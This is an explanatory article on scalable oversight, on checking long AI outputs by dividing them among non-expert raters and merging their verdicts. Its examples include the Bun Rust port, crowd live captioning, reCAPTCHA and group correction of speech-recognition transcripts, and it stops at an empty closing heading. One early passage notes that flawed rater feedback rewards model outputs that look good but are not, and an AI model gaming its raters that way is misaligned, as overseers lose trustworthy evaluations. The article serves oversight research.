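# Checking long AI outputs by dividing them among non-expert raters and merging their judgements

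## Why long AI outputs are hard to check, and what dividing the work means

AI systems write reports, summaries, transcripts and computer programs much faster than people can read them. One proposed way to check a long output is to divide it among many non-expert raters, meaning people with no training in its subject or in rating. Each rater judges a part, and a rule then combines their judgements into a verdict on the whole. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided.

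A recent software project shows how long AI outputs can be. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and until 2026 most of it was written in the programming language Zig, in 535,496 lines. That May its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time to translate those lines into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days under one engineer and that the change he merged added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. Otherwise he relied on a test suite with more than a million checks, and on further copies of Claude that saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke),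 all of which Bun's developers have since fixed.

Mathematicians have the same trouble with people who are less careful than Sumner. Thomas Bloom runs a website on Paul Erdős's math problems. In the Science News article *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, he asked "Who's going to be able to check this?" about the hundreds of pages of mathematics that some people produce with AI but cannot read themselves.

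### Too hard, or too much

An output can be hard to judge because it is too difficult for the people judging it or because there is too much of it, and researchers use "scalable oversight" for both problems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it in terms of difficulty, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the name "amplified oversight" for work on difficulty, because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight across a large number of inputs.

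In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

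Dividing the work mainly helps with the amount of material to check. It helps with hard judgements only if they can be split into easy ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the hope that they can to two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which people supervise simple subproblems and combine the results.

Raters' mistakes matter partly because developers use their judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's outputs, the developer turns those judgements into a reward, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. If raters overlook an invented statistic on page 30 of a report, training rewards the model for a report that contains it. Jain and colleagues warn that such unreliable feedback encourages behaviour that looks good but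 isn't. Developers also use human judgements to evaluate finished models, and an overlooked fault then makes a model look safer or more accurate than it is.

AI systems can do some of the rating, often better than a typical recruit. Jain and colleagues asked 475 people recruited online whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The average person was right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the people's combined verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Having people rate those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

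*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on a harder set of 3,957 safety-related questions. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, but the rules the researchers tried for choosing between the two answers did no better on average than using whichever source was stronger.

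### How to tell whether non-experts succeeded

Oversight researchers can't tell whether a method for checking an output worked if nobody can check the output. Bowman and colleagues get around this with a design called sandwiching, which they credit to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researcher picks a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique they like except consulting the experts or their written materials. The experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical background try to make a model give sound medical advice, and clinicians then judge how well they did.

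Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of the experts. In one of their two tasks, participants answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and had five minutes for each question. They could chat with an AI model that had access to the story but made frequent mistakes. Across this task and the other, a set of exam questions, people using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

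Those numbers come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant on each task who did so well unaided that they no longer counted as lacking the relevant skill. Each person worked alone on the whole question, so the study didn't test dividing the work. But shared checking can be measured the same way, by comparing the raters' judgements with a trusted answer they never see while they work.

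### Cutting, assigning and merging

Suppose an AI system has written a twelve-passage report on a town's bus service, and an organiser wants a group of residents to check it. The work has three steps.

The organiser first divides the report into units, the smallest pieces that receive their own judgement. A unit might be a word, a clause, a step in an argument or a whole passage. Small units make the questions simpler. Jain and colleagues had their raters judge single sentences instead of whole responses because this made it easier to collect trustworthy reference answers. But small units also remove context, so raters may miss that a true sentence is misleading where it appears. For the bus report, each passage is a unit.

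Next the organiser assigns the units to people. Coverage is the share of the output that at least one rater has dealt with, and the aim is 100%. In live captioning the word has a narrower sense, the share of spoken words that appear in the caption in time. Overlap means giving the same unit to more than one rater, so that one careless reader does not decide the result alone. For example, if 12 passages each go to three people, there are 36 readings, and the organiser needs nine raters if each reads four passages.

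An average of three readers per passage does not guarantee that every passage is read. If the organiser chose the passage for each of the 36 readings at random, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one passage went unread. Someone has to plan the assignment or keep track of which passages are still unread.

The last step is merging, and the choice of rule matters. The simplest rule joins partial texts, as when several people each type a few seconds of a lecture and software combines the pieces into one transcript. Under a majority vote, a sentence counts as false if two of three raters call it false. Averaging suits scores, so marks of 3, 4 and 5 for a passage become a 4. The weakest-link rule rejects the whole output if raters judge any one unit bad, so one failed passage out of twelve is enough to reject the bus report.

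Voting improves accuracy less than it would if raters made mistakes independently. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, taking the most common answer among an average of 5.5 raters per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time, independently of one another, their majority would be right in about 90% of cases. The gap suggests that people tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, and adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

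Averaging has a different weakness, since high scores can hide a low one. If eleven passages of the bus report score 5 out of 5 and one dangerously wrong passage scores 1, the report averages 4.7 and looks excellent. The weakest-link rule catches that passage, and it suits work whose parts depend on one another. In its account of a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic notes that one faulty step in a proof can invalidate everything after it. But under this rule one mistaken rater can also cause a sound report to be rejected, and this becomes more likely as the number of passages grows. An organiser can reduce this risk by having raters vote on each passage and then applying the weakest-link rule across passages. How much that helps depends on how often raters reject sound passages (false alarms) and accept faulty ones (misses).

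### Dividing the text or dividing the questions

So far the organiser has divided the text, so each resident has read only some of the report. The organiser could instead divide the questions by letting everyone read the whole report and asking each person about different points. One person might check the figures, another the quotations, and a third whether the recommendations follow from the findings. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, do this with AI judges, giving each one the complete work but only a share of the requirements to rule on.

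Dividing the questions and dividing the text relieve different burdens, so evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for the other. Dividing the questions means a rater doesn't have to keep dozens of requirements in mind at once, but it doesn't reduce the reading. Nine residents who each read the whole bus report read 108 passages in total, compared with 36 when the organiser divides the text. Dividing the questions would not help with the Bun port, because every reviewer would still have a million lines to read. Dividing the text does reduce the reading, but no rater sees the whole text.

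How much that matters depends on where the errors are. Suppose a table in the bus report shows weekly passengers falling from 41,000 to 36,000, but according to its summary, ridership grew. A resident who reads only the summary approves it because it is clear and plausible, and another who reads only the table approves it because the figures match the bus company's records. Both are right about what they were asked. Every part has been checked, and the report passes even under the weakest-link rule, although its summary contradicts its table.

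This is an error across parts, which a reader can see only by reading two or more parts together. Having more raters read each passage doesn't help unless one of them happens to receive both the table and the summary. Twelve passages form 66 pairs. A rater with four passages can compare six pairs, so nine raters can compare at most 54, and even the best assignment leaves 12 pairs that nobody sees together. Coverage is much lower for longer reports. With 100 passages there are 4,950 pairs, and the same scheme (three readers per passage, four passages per rater) takes 75 raters, who can compare at most 450 pairs. The organiser can deliberately pair the summary with each passage, or ask one person only whether the summary fits the table, but both remedies require guessing where contradictions are likely.

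An error inside one part, such as a column of figures that adds up wrongly, is easier to catch, because someone who knows enough can find it without seeing the other parts. One of Bun's regressions came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig's "assert" runs the code inside its brackets in every version of the program. The Rust command that replaced it is removed from the released version, along with the code inside its brackets, which in this case included a step the program needed. A Rust programmer might have spotted the problem from that one line. A thousand untrained readers with one line each probably would not, because dividing a text gives each person less to read without reducing the knowledge needed to check it.

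### Where software can do the checking

Some very long outputs don't need a crowd of readers to check them. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel can check every step. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, about thirteen times the size of the Bun change, and nobody has to read them to know the theorem follows.

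People still have to read the theorem. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, explain that a user must trust the kernel and also check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The statement and the claim can differ in small ways. In Lean, for instance, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a formula that is undefined on paper has a value in Lean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Lean's main mathematical library, but a new result often has no existing statement to compare against.

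*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, calls this kind of mistake a misformalization, meaning a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one. Contributors to the library have fixed 291 of them, and people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 formal conjectures for AI systems to prove or disprove. Software decides whether a proof passes, but Bloom personally reviewed each machine-written statement. Reviewing a statement requires an expert, and there is little to divide because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

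A report on a bus service has no formal statement to check it against, and neither do most summaries or translations. Programs usually fall in between, because tests can check much of what a program does but not all of it. The Bun port passed its entire test suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still contained the 19 regressions.

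## Live captions typed by groups of untrained people

Most hearing people in a room can understand what a speaker says, but one untrained person can't type fast enough to caption it live. Deaf and hard of hearing people need the words on a screen within about five seconds to take part in a class or a conversation. *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts* (Lasecki, Miller and colleagues, 2012) puts natural speech at 141 words a minute on average and as high as 231. The study's 20 volunteers typed 77 words a minute in an ordinary typing test. Professional stenographers can keep up after two or three years of training on a special keyboard, but they cost $120 to $200 an hour and customers have to book them in advance.

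Lasecki and colleagues built a system called Legion:Scribe that divides captioning among several untrained typists. They all listen to the same live audio, each types as much as they can, and software joins the fragments into one caption. This tests ways of assigning parts and merging the results, but not checking, because the typists produce a text instead of judging one.

Captioning also has a correct answer, so how well the group did is easy to measure. The researchers took four five-minute clips of electrical engineering and chemistry lectures from MIT's free online courses and paid for professional transcripts. They corrected a number of errors and omissions in the transcripts, and could then compare every word the volunteers typed with what the lecturer had said.

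### Steering typists to different seconds

Ten typists are not much better than one if they all type the same words. This is a risk because a speaker's emphasis makes some words stand out to everybody.

The researchers first tried cutting the audio into segments and giving each segment to one person. They dropped this approach because typists took a while to get into the flow of each new segment, which made their captions late. Typists also tended to put quality ahead of speed, whereas with a continuous stream they remember to hurry.

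In the final design, every typist hears the whole lecture, but the audio alternates between four loud seconds and six quiet ones. Each typist's cycle starts at a different moment. With ten typists one second apart, every moment of the lecture is loud for four of them. A signal on the screen marks the loud periods, and typists earn a higher reward for words they type during them. They may keep typing through the quiet periods if they can.

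The steering led participants to concentrate on their assigned periods. On the electrical engineering material, they typed 54.7% of the words spoken in those periods and 23.3% of the words spoken outside them. On the chemistry material, the figures were 50.4% and 15.4%. Two typists with steered audio reached 50% coverage, while it took six without it.

Every typist listens to the whole clip but types only part of it, so they hear the start of a sentence before they have to type the end. This doesn't reduce anyone's listening time, and ten typists spend a combined 50 minutes on a five-minute clip. Similarly, raters checking a long report could each read all of it but be responsible for only a few passages, which would give them the context but save no reading time.

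### Joining the fragments

The typed fragments overlap, contain misspellings and arrive at different times, so sorting words by arrival would scramble the sentence. Lasecki and colleagues' first solution was multiple sequence alignment, a procedure geneticists use to compare related DNA sequences by writing them one above another and inserting gaps until matching letters fall in the same column. The researchers adapted an existing alignment program by replacing its model of genetic mutation with a model of typing mistakes based on keyboard layout. For example, someone aiming for "a" is more likely to hit "q", which is next to it, than "m".

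Their example comes from six typists captioning a lecturer who called learning a "suitcase word". Part of the alignment looks like this, with a dash where a person typed nothing:

| Typist | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suitcase | word | though | right |
| 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | suitcase | word | though | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | right |
| 5 | suitcase | – | though | – |
| 6 | suitcfse | word | though | right |
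| Merged | suitcase | word | though | right |

The software lines up the fragments letter by letter, takes a majority vote in each column, and then deletes the gaps. In the sixth column of "suitcase", three people typed "a" and one typed "f", so the software keeps "a". Typist 2 typed nothing in this stretch, but that did no harm because a gap evidently doesn't count as a vote against a word. Later, the merged caption includes an "of" that only typist 1 had typed.

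In the example, voting corrected one typist's slip but not a mistake that three of the six typists made. In an earlier draft, Lasecki and colleagues give the speaker's next words as "Right, so there". Those three typists wrote "learning" at that point, and the merged caption reads "right so learning".

Finding the best alignment takes much longer as the number of typists grows, so the researchers also wrote a faster version for live use. It stores the typed words as points in a network. When someone types a word that another person has just entered, the software treats both entries as one point. Each word is linked to the words that people typed next, and a link gets more weight when several typists agree on it or when the two words often occur together in English. To produce the caption, the software starts at one word and keeps following the heaviest link. It then inserts strongly supported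 words that weren't on that path where they fit best. This takes a few milliseconds but doesn't guarantee the best alignment.

### How good the captions were

The researchers scored captions on coverage, precision and word error rate. Coverage is the share of spoken words that appeared in the caption within ten seconds. Precision is the share of words in the caption that the speaker said in that time. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so lower is better.

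| | Coverage | Precision | Word error rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typist, on average | 29.0% | 87.4% | 60.9% | |
| Ten typists, merged | 74% | 80.3% | 45.1% | 2.89 seconds |
| Professional stenographer | 88.5% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 4.38 seconds |
| Speech recognition software | 32.3% | 48% | 63.4% | |

The 80.3% precision and 45.1% error rate come from a setting that balances precision with coverage. Coverage at that setting was 66% instead of 74%.

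The group was faster than the professional, because someone in a group of ten has usually just started typing and hasn't fallen behind yet. It also captured far more of the lecture than any single member did. But its captions had about four times as many errors as the professional's and left out more than a quarter of the spoken words.

Lasecki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that groups of non-experts can achieve better coverage than a professional. They base this on a different figure, 93.2%, the share of words that at least one of the ten people typed. A deaf student would not have seen all those words, because the student reads the merged caption. That caption was missing 26% of the words, about 7% because nobody typed them and about 19% because the software lost them in merging.

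The researchers also hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. Their only instruction was a 40-second video. Eighteen of these workers captioned the same 20 minutes of lectures for a total of $13.84 and together covered 78.0% of the words, fewer than the ten volunteers had. Groups of three covered 59.7% on average. Six such groups would together have covered more than 99% if they had missed words independently, though the 18 workers may not all have been typing at the same time.

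### Words that everyone missed

The same kind of calculation measures how much the volunteers' omissions overlapped. The average volunteer typed 29% of the words and so missed 71%. If each person missed words independently of the others, the chance that all ten would miss a given word would be 0.71<sup>10</sup>, or 3.3%, and the group would cover 96.7% of the words. The group actually covered 93.2%, so it missed about twice as many words as ten independent typists would have.

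The comparison is different for smaller groups. Lasecki and colleagues found that four typists covered nearly 80%. The figure for seven is about 90%, according to the project page of ROC HCI, the University of Rochester group that developed the system.

| Typists | Coverage if omissions were independent | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 74.6% | nearly 80% |
| 7 | 90.9% | about 90% |
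| 10 | 96.7% | 93.2% |

Four typists together caught more words than they would have if each had missed words independently. This was probably because steering had them concentrate on different seconds of the audio, which made them less likely to miss the same words. With ten typists the advantage was gone, because most of the words still missing were ones that nearly everybody missed.

A stricter calculation accounts for the steering. Suppose the audio is always loud for four typists and quiet for six, and they type words at the rates measured on the electrical engineering material. If they missed words independently, all ten would miss a word with probability 0.453<sup>4</sup> × 0.767<sup>6</sup>, or 0.9%. The chemistry rates give 2.2%. If the 93.2% came from typists with steered audio, they together missed 6.8% of the words, whereas independent typists would have missed one or two percent.

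Some of these shared misses are harmless. According to Lasecki and colleagues, many of the remaining gaps are differences in phrasing, such as "anybody" where the speaker said "anyone", which the scoring treats as a missed word. Others are more serious because they leave out words a student may need. In one chemistry clip, no one typed the spoken word "non-aqueous". The researchers blame the reward scheme, which paid too little extra for long or complicated words, so people tended to skip them.

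The same thing could happen with a group checking a report. Most readers will look at the opening claims and the round numbers, but may skip a technical term or a dense footnote. Adding readers does little to catch faults that everyone tends to skip, as Jain and colleagues' sentence ratings also suggested. The captioning study suggests that it would partly help to assign people to specific parts and pay them more for the parts they would rather skip.

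### Why adding people can lower precision

The merged captions had a precision of 80.3%, compared with 87.4% for the average volunteer's own typing. This was partly because the software sometimes included the same word twice, and the scoring counted the repeat as an error.

In a 100-word clip, the average volunteer gets 29 words right and, at 87.4% precision, also types about four wrong words. Ten volunteers type many of the same correct words, so together they get about 93 right. Their mistakes are less likely to be the same. If all the mistakes are different, there are about 42 wrong words, and precision falls to 69%. Raters looking for faults in a report would have the same problem, since several may find the same real fault while each adds different false alarms.

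The usual fix is to require agreement, for example by leaving out any word that only one person typed. This removes most mistakes, but also correct words that only one person caught. Under the same assumption of independence, ten typists who each catch 29% of the words would together cover 96.7% if the software requires one typist per word, 83.4% if it requires two, and 59.0% if it requires three. Legion:Scribe lets users make this choice with a slider between "Most Accurate" and "Most Complete".

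Lasecki and Bigham (2012), in *Online Quality Control for Real-Time Crowd Captioning*, measured how requiring agreement between workers affects precision and coverage. They had 42 Mechanical Turk workers caption 20 minutes of lectures for $9.55 in total. With no agreement required, the precision of the workers' words was 57.9%. When the software accepted only words that at least two people had typed within ten seconds of each other, precision rose to 81.2%, but coverage fell. Coverage dropped severely when more than a small proportion of the workers had to agree. Requiring agreement also makes captions slower, because the software has to wait for a second person to type each word.

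The researchers' other method filtered out workers instead of words. For each worker, the software calculated the share of their recent words that someone else had also typed. Excluding workers whose share was below 10% raised precision from 82.9% to 93.2% and left coverage unchanged. The two methods started from different levels of precision, so their gains are not directly comparable. According to the paper's abstract, precision rose to 81.2% with coverage nearly unchanged, but in the results that gain came from the word filter, which reduced coverage.

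Filtering out people did so little harm because the worst contributions had nothing to do with the lecture. About a quarter of the workers gave clearly bad input, mostly because they had misunderstood the instructions or couldn't hear the audio. The interface beeped before each bonus period, and one worker typed "beep" while another typed "tring". A third worker typed 65 words complaining that there was no sound. Few workers seemed malicious, and those who started badly did not improve, so an organiser could remove them early.

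Making this filter too strict can reduce precision. In one clip, raising the required share too far excluded good workers too, so the mistakes of those who remained counted for more. A worker who catches difficult words that everyone else misses will also agree with the others less often, so the filter will treat that person as less reliable, though the experiment didn't test this. This matters little in captioning, since even the best typist mostly types ordinary words. But if only one rater notices that a report's summary contradicts its table, the same filter would remove the most useful judgement.

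### Making the work easier

In 2013 Lasecki, Miller and Bigham introduced TimeWarp to try to get more from each typist. It slows down the part of the audio that a person has to type and speeds up the rest. *Scribe* (2017), an overview of the project published in Communications of the ACM, describes a 13-second cycle. Each typist is responsible for 3.25 seconds of speech and hears it at half speed, which takes 6.5 seconds. The other 9.75 seconds play at one and a half times normal speed and also take 6.5 seconds, so the typist has caught up with the live lecture by the end of the cycle. Four groups with staggered cycles cover the whole lecture.

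The researchers tested this on a two-and-a-half-minute clip with 139 Mechanical Turk workers, who submitted 257 captions. After discarding the worst captions, they found that, compared with normal playback, TimeWarp increased coverage by 11.4% and precision by 12.6%, and reduced the delay by 16.8%. The shorter delay surprised them, since slowing speech down should increase it. They suggest that workers could now type along with the speaker, whereas at normal speed they had to remember a phrase and type it afterwards.

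TimeWarp helped 24 local volunteers, most of them students, less. Their delay fell from 4.34 to 3.36 seconds, but coverage rose by only 1.4 percentage points and precision by 1.8, and neither increase was statistically significant. They were already typing most of their assigned words, so they had less to gain from an easier task.

Another approach fits the amount of work to the person. In *Adaptive Time Windows for Real-Time Crowd Captioning*, Murphy, Lasecki and colleagues (2013) gave typists longer segments after they did well and shorter ones after they fell behind. Average coverage per person was 22.8% among 12 Mechanical Turk workers under this scheme, compared with 14.8% among 12 whose segments had a fixed length. Precision was slightly lower under the adaptive scheme, but the difference could have been due to chance.

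However, the software measured how well each person was doing by comparing their typing with a finished transcript. There is no such transcript during a live lecture, just as there is no answer key for a new report. Murphy and colleagues suggest using agreement with other workers instead, but they didn't test this. They would also need a way to schedule the work, since segments that keep changing length no longer fit together to cover the whole lecture.

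### Better ways to merge

The software had lost more words than the typists had missed, so it was worth improving. *Text Alignment for Real-Time Crowd Captioning* (Naim, Gildea and colleagues, 2013) returned to sequence alignment but lined up whole words instead of letters. The original alignment program combines the most similar captions first and can't undo an early mistake. The new method compares all the captions together, using a search that can trade some accuracy for speed. It then takes a vote at each position and drops any word with fewer than two votes.

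Naim and colleagues reported accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate. Their results on the same four lecture clips convert to an average error rate of 42.6% for the new method and 57.4% for the older word network. Lasecki and colleagues, however, had earlier reported an error rate of 45.1% for the older system on those clips. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, at 14.8 percentage points by the first comparison and 2.5 by the second. The new method's error rate was still far above the professional's 10.9%.

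Naim and colleagues also varied the number of typists on one clip. Accuracy rose steeply up to seven typists but hardly at all after that, even with better merging.

To keep the computation short, the software divided the captions into chunks of several seconds and aligned each chunk separately. Kazemi, Lavaee and colleagues (2014), in *Sliding Alignment Windows for Real-Time Crowd Captioning*, found that this created errors at the boundaries, a weakness relevant to anyone who divides a long text. If one typist entered a word just before a cut and another entered it just after, the word could appear in the caption twice or not at all. Words near a cut also had less surrounding text to show their order.

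Their solution was to let the chunks overlap. The software aligns a five-second chunk, keeps the early part of the result, discards the part near the cut and starts the next chunk from there. With five-second chunks, accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 48.6% without overlap. That is almost as good as the best earlier result, which required 15-second chunks and therefore a longer wait. An organiser dividing a report could do much the same by having neighbouring raters' passages overlap by a paragraph. That would help with contradictions between neighbouring passages but not distant ones.

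### What readers thought of the captions

Error rates count every word equally, even though some words matter more to readers than others. In *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions*, Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham (2013) showed three captions of the same lecture to 48 students, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. A stenographer typed one, a group of 20 undergraduates using Legion:Scribe typed another, and speech recognition software produced the third. The students rated how easy each was to follow from 1 to 5. The group's caption averaged 3.15 and the stenographer's 3.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software's caption averaged 2.19.

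The students' comments favoured the group more clearly. Of those who commented on its caption, 25 were positive and 15 negative, compared with 10 positive and 32 negative for the stenographer's. The group's caption ran at 134 words a minute and the stenographer's at 181. Kushalnagar and colleagues think the typists in effect voted on what mattered most by leaving out hesitations and less important words, which brought the text closer to a comfortable reading speed.

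That makes the shared omissions look less harmful than the coverage figures suggested. If ten people all skip "um", nothing is lost. But the study asked students how easy the captions were to follow and didn't test what they learned from them. The students watched without sound, so they couldn't notice when a word like "non-aqueous" was missing. A smooth caption that lacked an important word could get a high rating, much as a fluent AI summary can please readers who don't know what it left out.

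### What speech recognition has changed

Legion:Scribe made sense when software was bad at captioning unfamiliar speakers. Lasecki and colleagues compared it with Dragon NaturallySpeaking 11.5, a consumer dictation program of the time. They did not adjust Dragon to the lecturers' voices, because a deaf student couldn't have done so. The program turned "two-fold axis" into "twenty four lexus". Phones, video-call programs and video websites now caption speech automatically without being adjusted to the speaker, and few people would recruit ten typists for an ordinary lecture. Professional captioners still work where mistakes have serious consequences, and elsewhere people are more likely to correct a machine's transcript than to type their own.

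However, even the poor software of 2012 was useful to a group because it made different mistakes from people. Lasecki and colleagues observed that the program tended to replace a word with one that sounded similar, while typists tended to use one that meant the same. A single typist caught 28.5% of the words, and adding the program raised the share caught by at least one of them to 55.3%. If the two had missed words independently, the figure would have been 51.6%. Adding the program to ten typists raised the share from 93.2% to 95.1%, so it caught more than a quarter of the words that all ten people had missed.

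## Machine transcripts corrected in small pieces

Correcting a machine's transcript resembles checking an AI-written report more than the typing in Legion:Scribe did, because the person compares the machine's output with what it should have been. Two projects divided this work among untrained people. reCAPTCHA showed website visitors single words from scanned books, and a 2025 experiment had students correct live captions in groups of three.

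### How reCAPTCHA used website visitors

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of a website, originally by asking visitors to type distorted letters that programs couldn't read. By 2008 people were solving more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues described using these puzzles to transcribe words from old books and newspapers that text-recognition software had failed to read. Such software fails on about 20% of words on faded, yellowed pages.

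Two different programs first read each scanned page. The system then lined up their outputs and marked a word as suspicious if their readings differed or if it wasn't in an English dictionary. About 96% of the marked words had been misread by at least one program. The system kept the programs' shared reading of each unmarked word and never showed those words to visitors.

Each puzzle showed a suspicious word and a control word with a known spelling, in random order and with extra distortion. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their other answer as a guess at the suspicious word.

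In captioning, Lasecki and Bigham tried to filter out bad workers by excluding people who rarely agreed with the others. Control words, whose correct readings are already known, are less likely to exclude good workers, because someone who reads a difficult word correctly when everyone else gets it wrong still passes the control word. An organiser checking a report could similarly mix in a few passages whose faults are already known.

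To merge the answers, the system gave each person one vote and each program half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. Suppose the faded word is "morning". If one program read it correctly, two people typing "morning" are enough, but if both programs got it wrong, three people are needed. When people disagreed, the system showed the word to more visitors. It discarded a word as unreadable if six people asked for a different one before any spelling won.

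Two answers were enough to settle 67.87% of the words, and only 4.06% needed six or more or were unreadable. The system therefore collected most of its extra answers for the difficult words, whereas giving every passage to three raters uses as much effort on the easy passages as on the hard ones.

The researchers tested the system on 50 New York Times articles from five years between 1860 and 1970, with professional transcripts as the answer key. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% right (216 errors), compared with 83.5% (3,976 errors) for a standard text-recognition program alone. The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors, so website visitors who saw each word without its sentence did almost as well as paid transcribers who could read the whole article.

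In its first year the system deciphered over 440 million words. Each puzzle took visitors about 13 seconds, the same as an ordinary CAPTCHA. A tick box that mostly tracks how the visitor's cursor moves has since replaced the word puzzle, according to an article from Harvard.

### Mistakes the software was sure of

If both programs misread a word in the same way and the result was in the dictionary, no visitor saw the word and the mistake went into the finished text. This could happen if both read a blurred "modern" as "modem".

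Von Ahn and colleagues found that both programs had correctly read 99.74% of the unmarked words. They also estimated that the system marked about a quarter of the words in a book. If the same was true of the newspaper articles, mistakes in unmarked words account for about 47 of the 216 errors. Showing each marked word to more visitors would not have removed any of those 47.

The most common errors came from the way the programs split a page into words. Sometimes both programs missed one or more words, so there was nothing to mark as suspicious. Choosing which parts of an AI-written summary to check would have the same weakness, because there is no sentence to choose when the summary leaves a fact out.

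Many current speech recognition programs give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, which can be used to choose words for people to check. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the scores of nine programs on 90 English recordings. For each transcript, they flagged words that scored below the cut-off that worked best, which can't be known without an answer key. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the program, and the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the mistakes. They had to leave out missing words, which have no score.

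By contrast, reCAPTCHA's rule caught about 99% of the words that at least one program had misread, if it marked a quarter of all words. The comparison is loose because print and speech are different problems. But comparing two programs' outputs exposes every mistake that only one of them makes, while a confidence score comes from the same program that made the mistake.

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 German speakers to correct three live transcripts each, working alone. People removed 47% of the errors when nothing was underlined, 48% when the software underlined the least certain words (about 4% of the text), and 45% when it underlined between 13% and 21%. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 4% underlined, people were more likely to fix the underlined errors but didn't fix more errors overall. The underlining may have drawn their attention away from the rest of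 the text.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, sending people the sentences an AI rater was least sure of raised overall accuracy, but this method leaves the AI rater's confident mistakes uncorrected. An organiser could also have people check a random sample of the confident passages to estimate how many mistakes remain there.

### Live captions corrected by groups of three

The same researchers tested shared correction in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Most of their 75 participants were computer science undergraduates. Sixty of them corrected the captions of a ten-minute German science video in groups of three, and a control group of 15 only watched the video.

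In the video, a professional speaker said 1,381 words. The researchers chose a machine transcript of average quality, with a word error rate of 9.3%, or about 128 mistakes. Its words appeared one at a time in a shared document as the speaker said them, and each editor's changes showed up in a different colour. The video never paused, and the editors didn't communicate with one another.

Five groups tried each of four ways of sharing the work:

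| Method | How the three editors shared the work | Word error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All three corrected whatever they liked | 6.2% |
| Delayed | They heard the audio 0, 10 and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
| Chunked | They took turns correcting short pieces of the text | 6.3% |
| Mixed | Two took turns, and the third proofread 10 seconds behind | 5.8% |

The delayed method staggers the three editors so they listen to different parts of the video at any moment, and each part gets three readings in a row. The chunked method splits the text into pieces and makes one editor responsible for each. Under both methods, editors could still change words outside their own part.

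On average, the groups corrected a third of the mistakes, leaving about 86 and lowering the error rate to 6.2%. The best and worst methods differed by 0.7 percentage points, or about ten words, which could easily be chance with only five groups per method.

The methods differed more in how they felt to use. In the parallel groups, most editors reported editing conflicts, where two people get in each other's way while changing the text. Editors preferred working in chunks, which reduced these conflicts and gave them more time to go over their own piece. Delays didn't improve accuracy, and deaf and hard of hearing people told the researchers they wanted captions with as little delay as possible. Chunks therefore look like the best choice for live captions, although the mixed method had the lowest error rate and might do better in a larger test.

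Another way to handle conflicts is to let one person decide. In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), Wu and Jain had hearing people correct live captions of a deaf or hard of hearing speaker. The hearing person could replace a word or mark it as doubtful, and the speaker could accept the change, revise it or undo it. This works because the speaker knows what they meant to say. Raters checking a report usually have no such person to ask, but they can avoid conflicts by recording separate verdicts instead of changing a shared text.

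### What the group experiment leaves open

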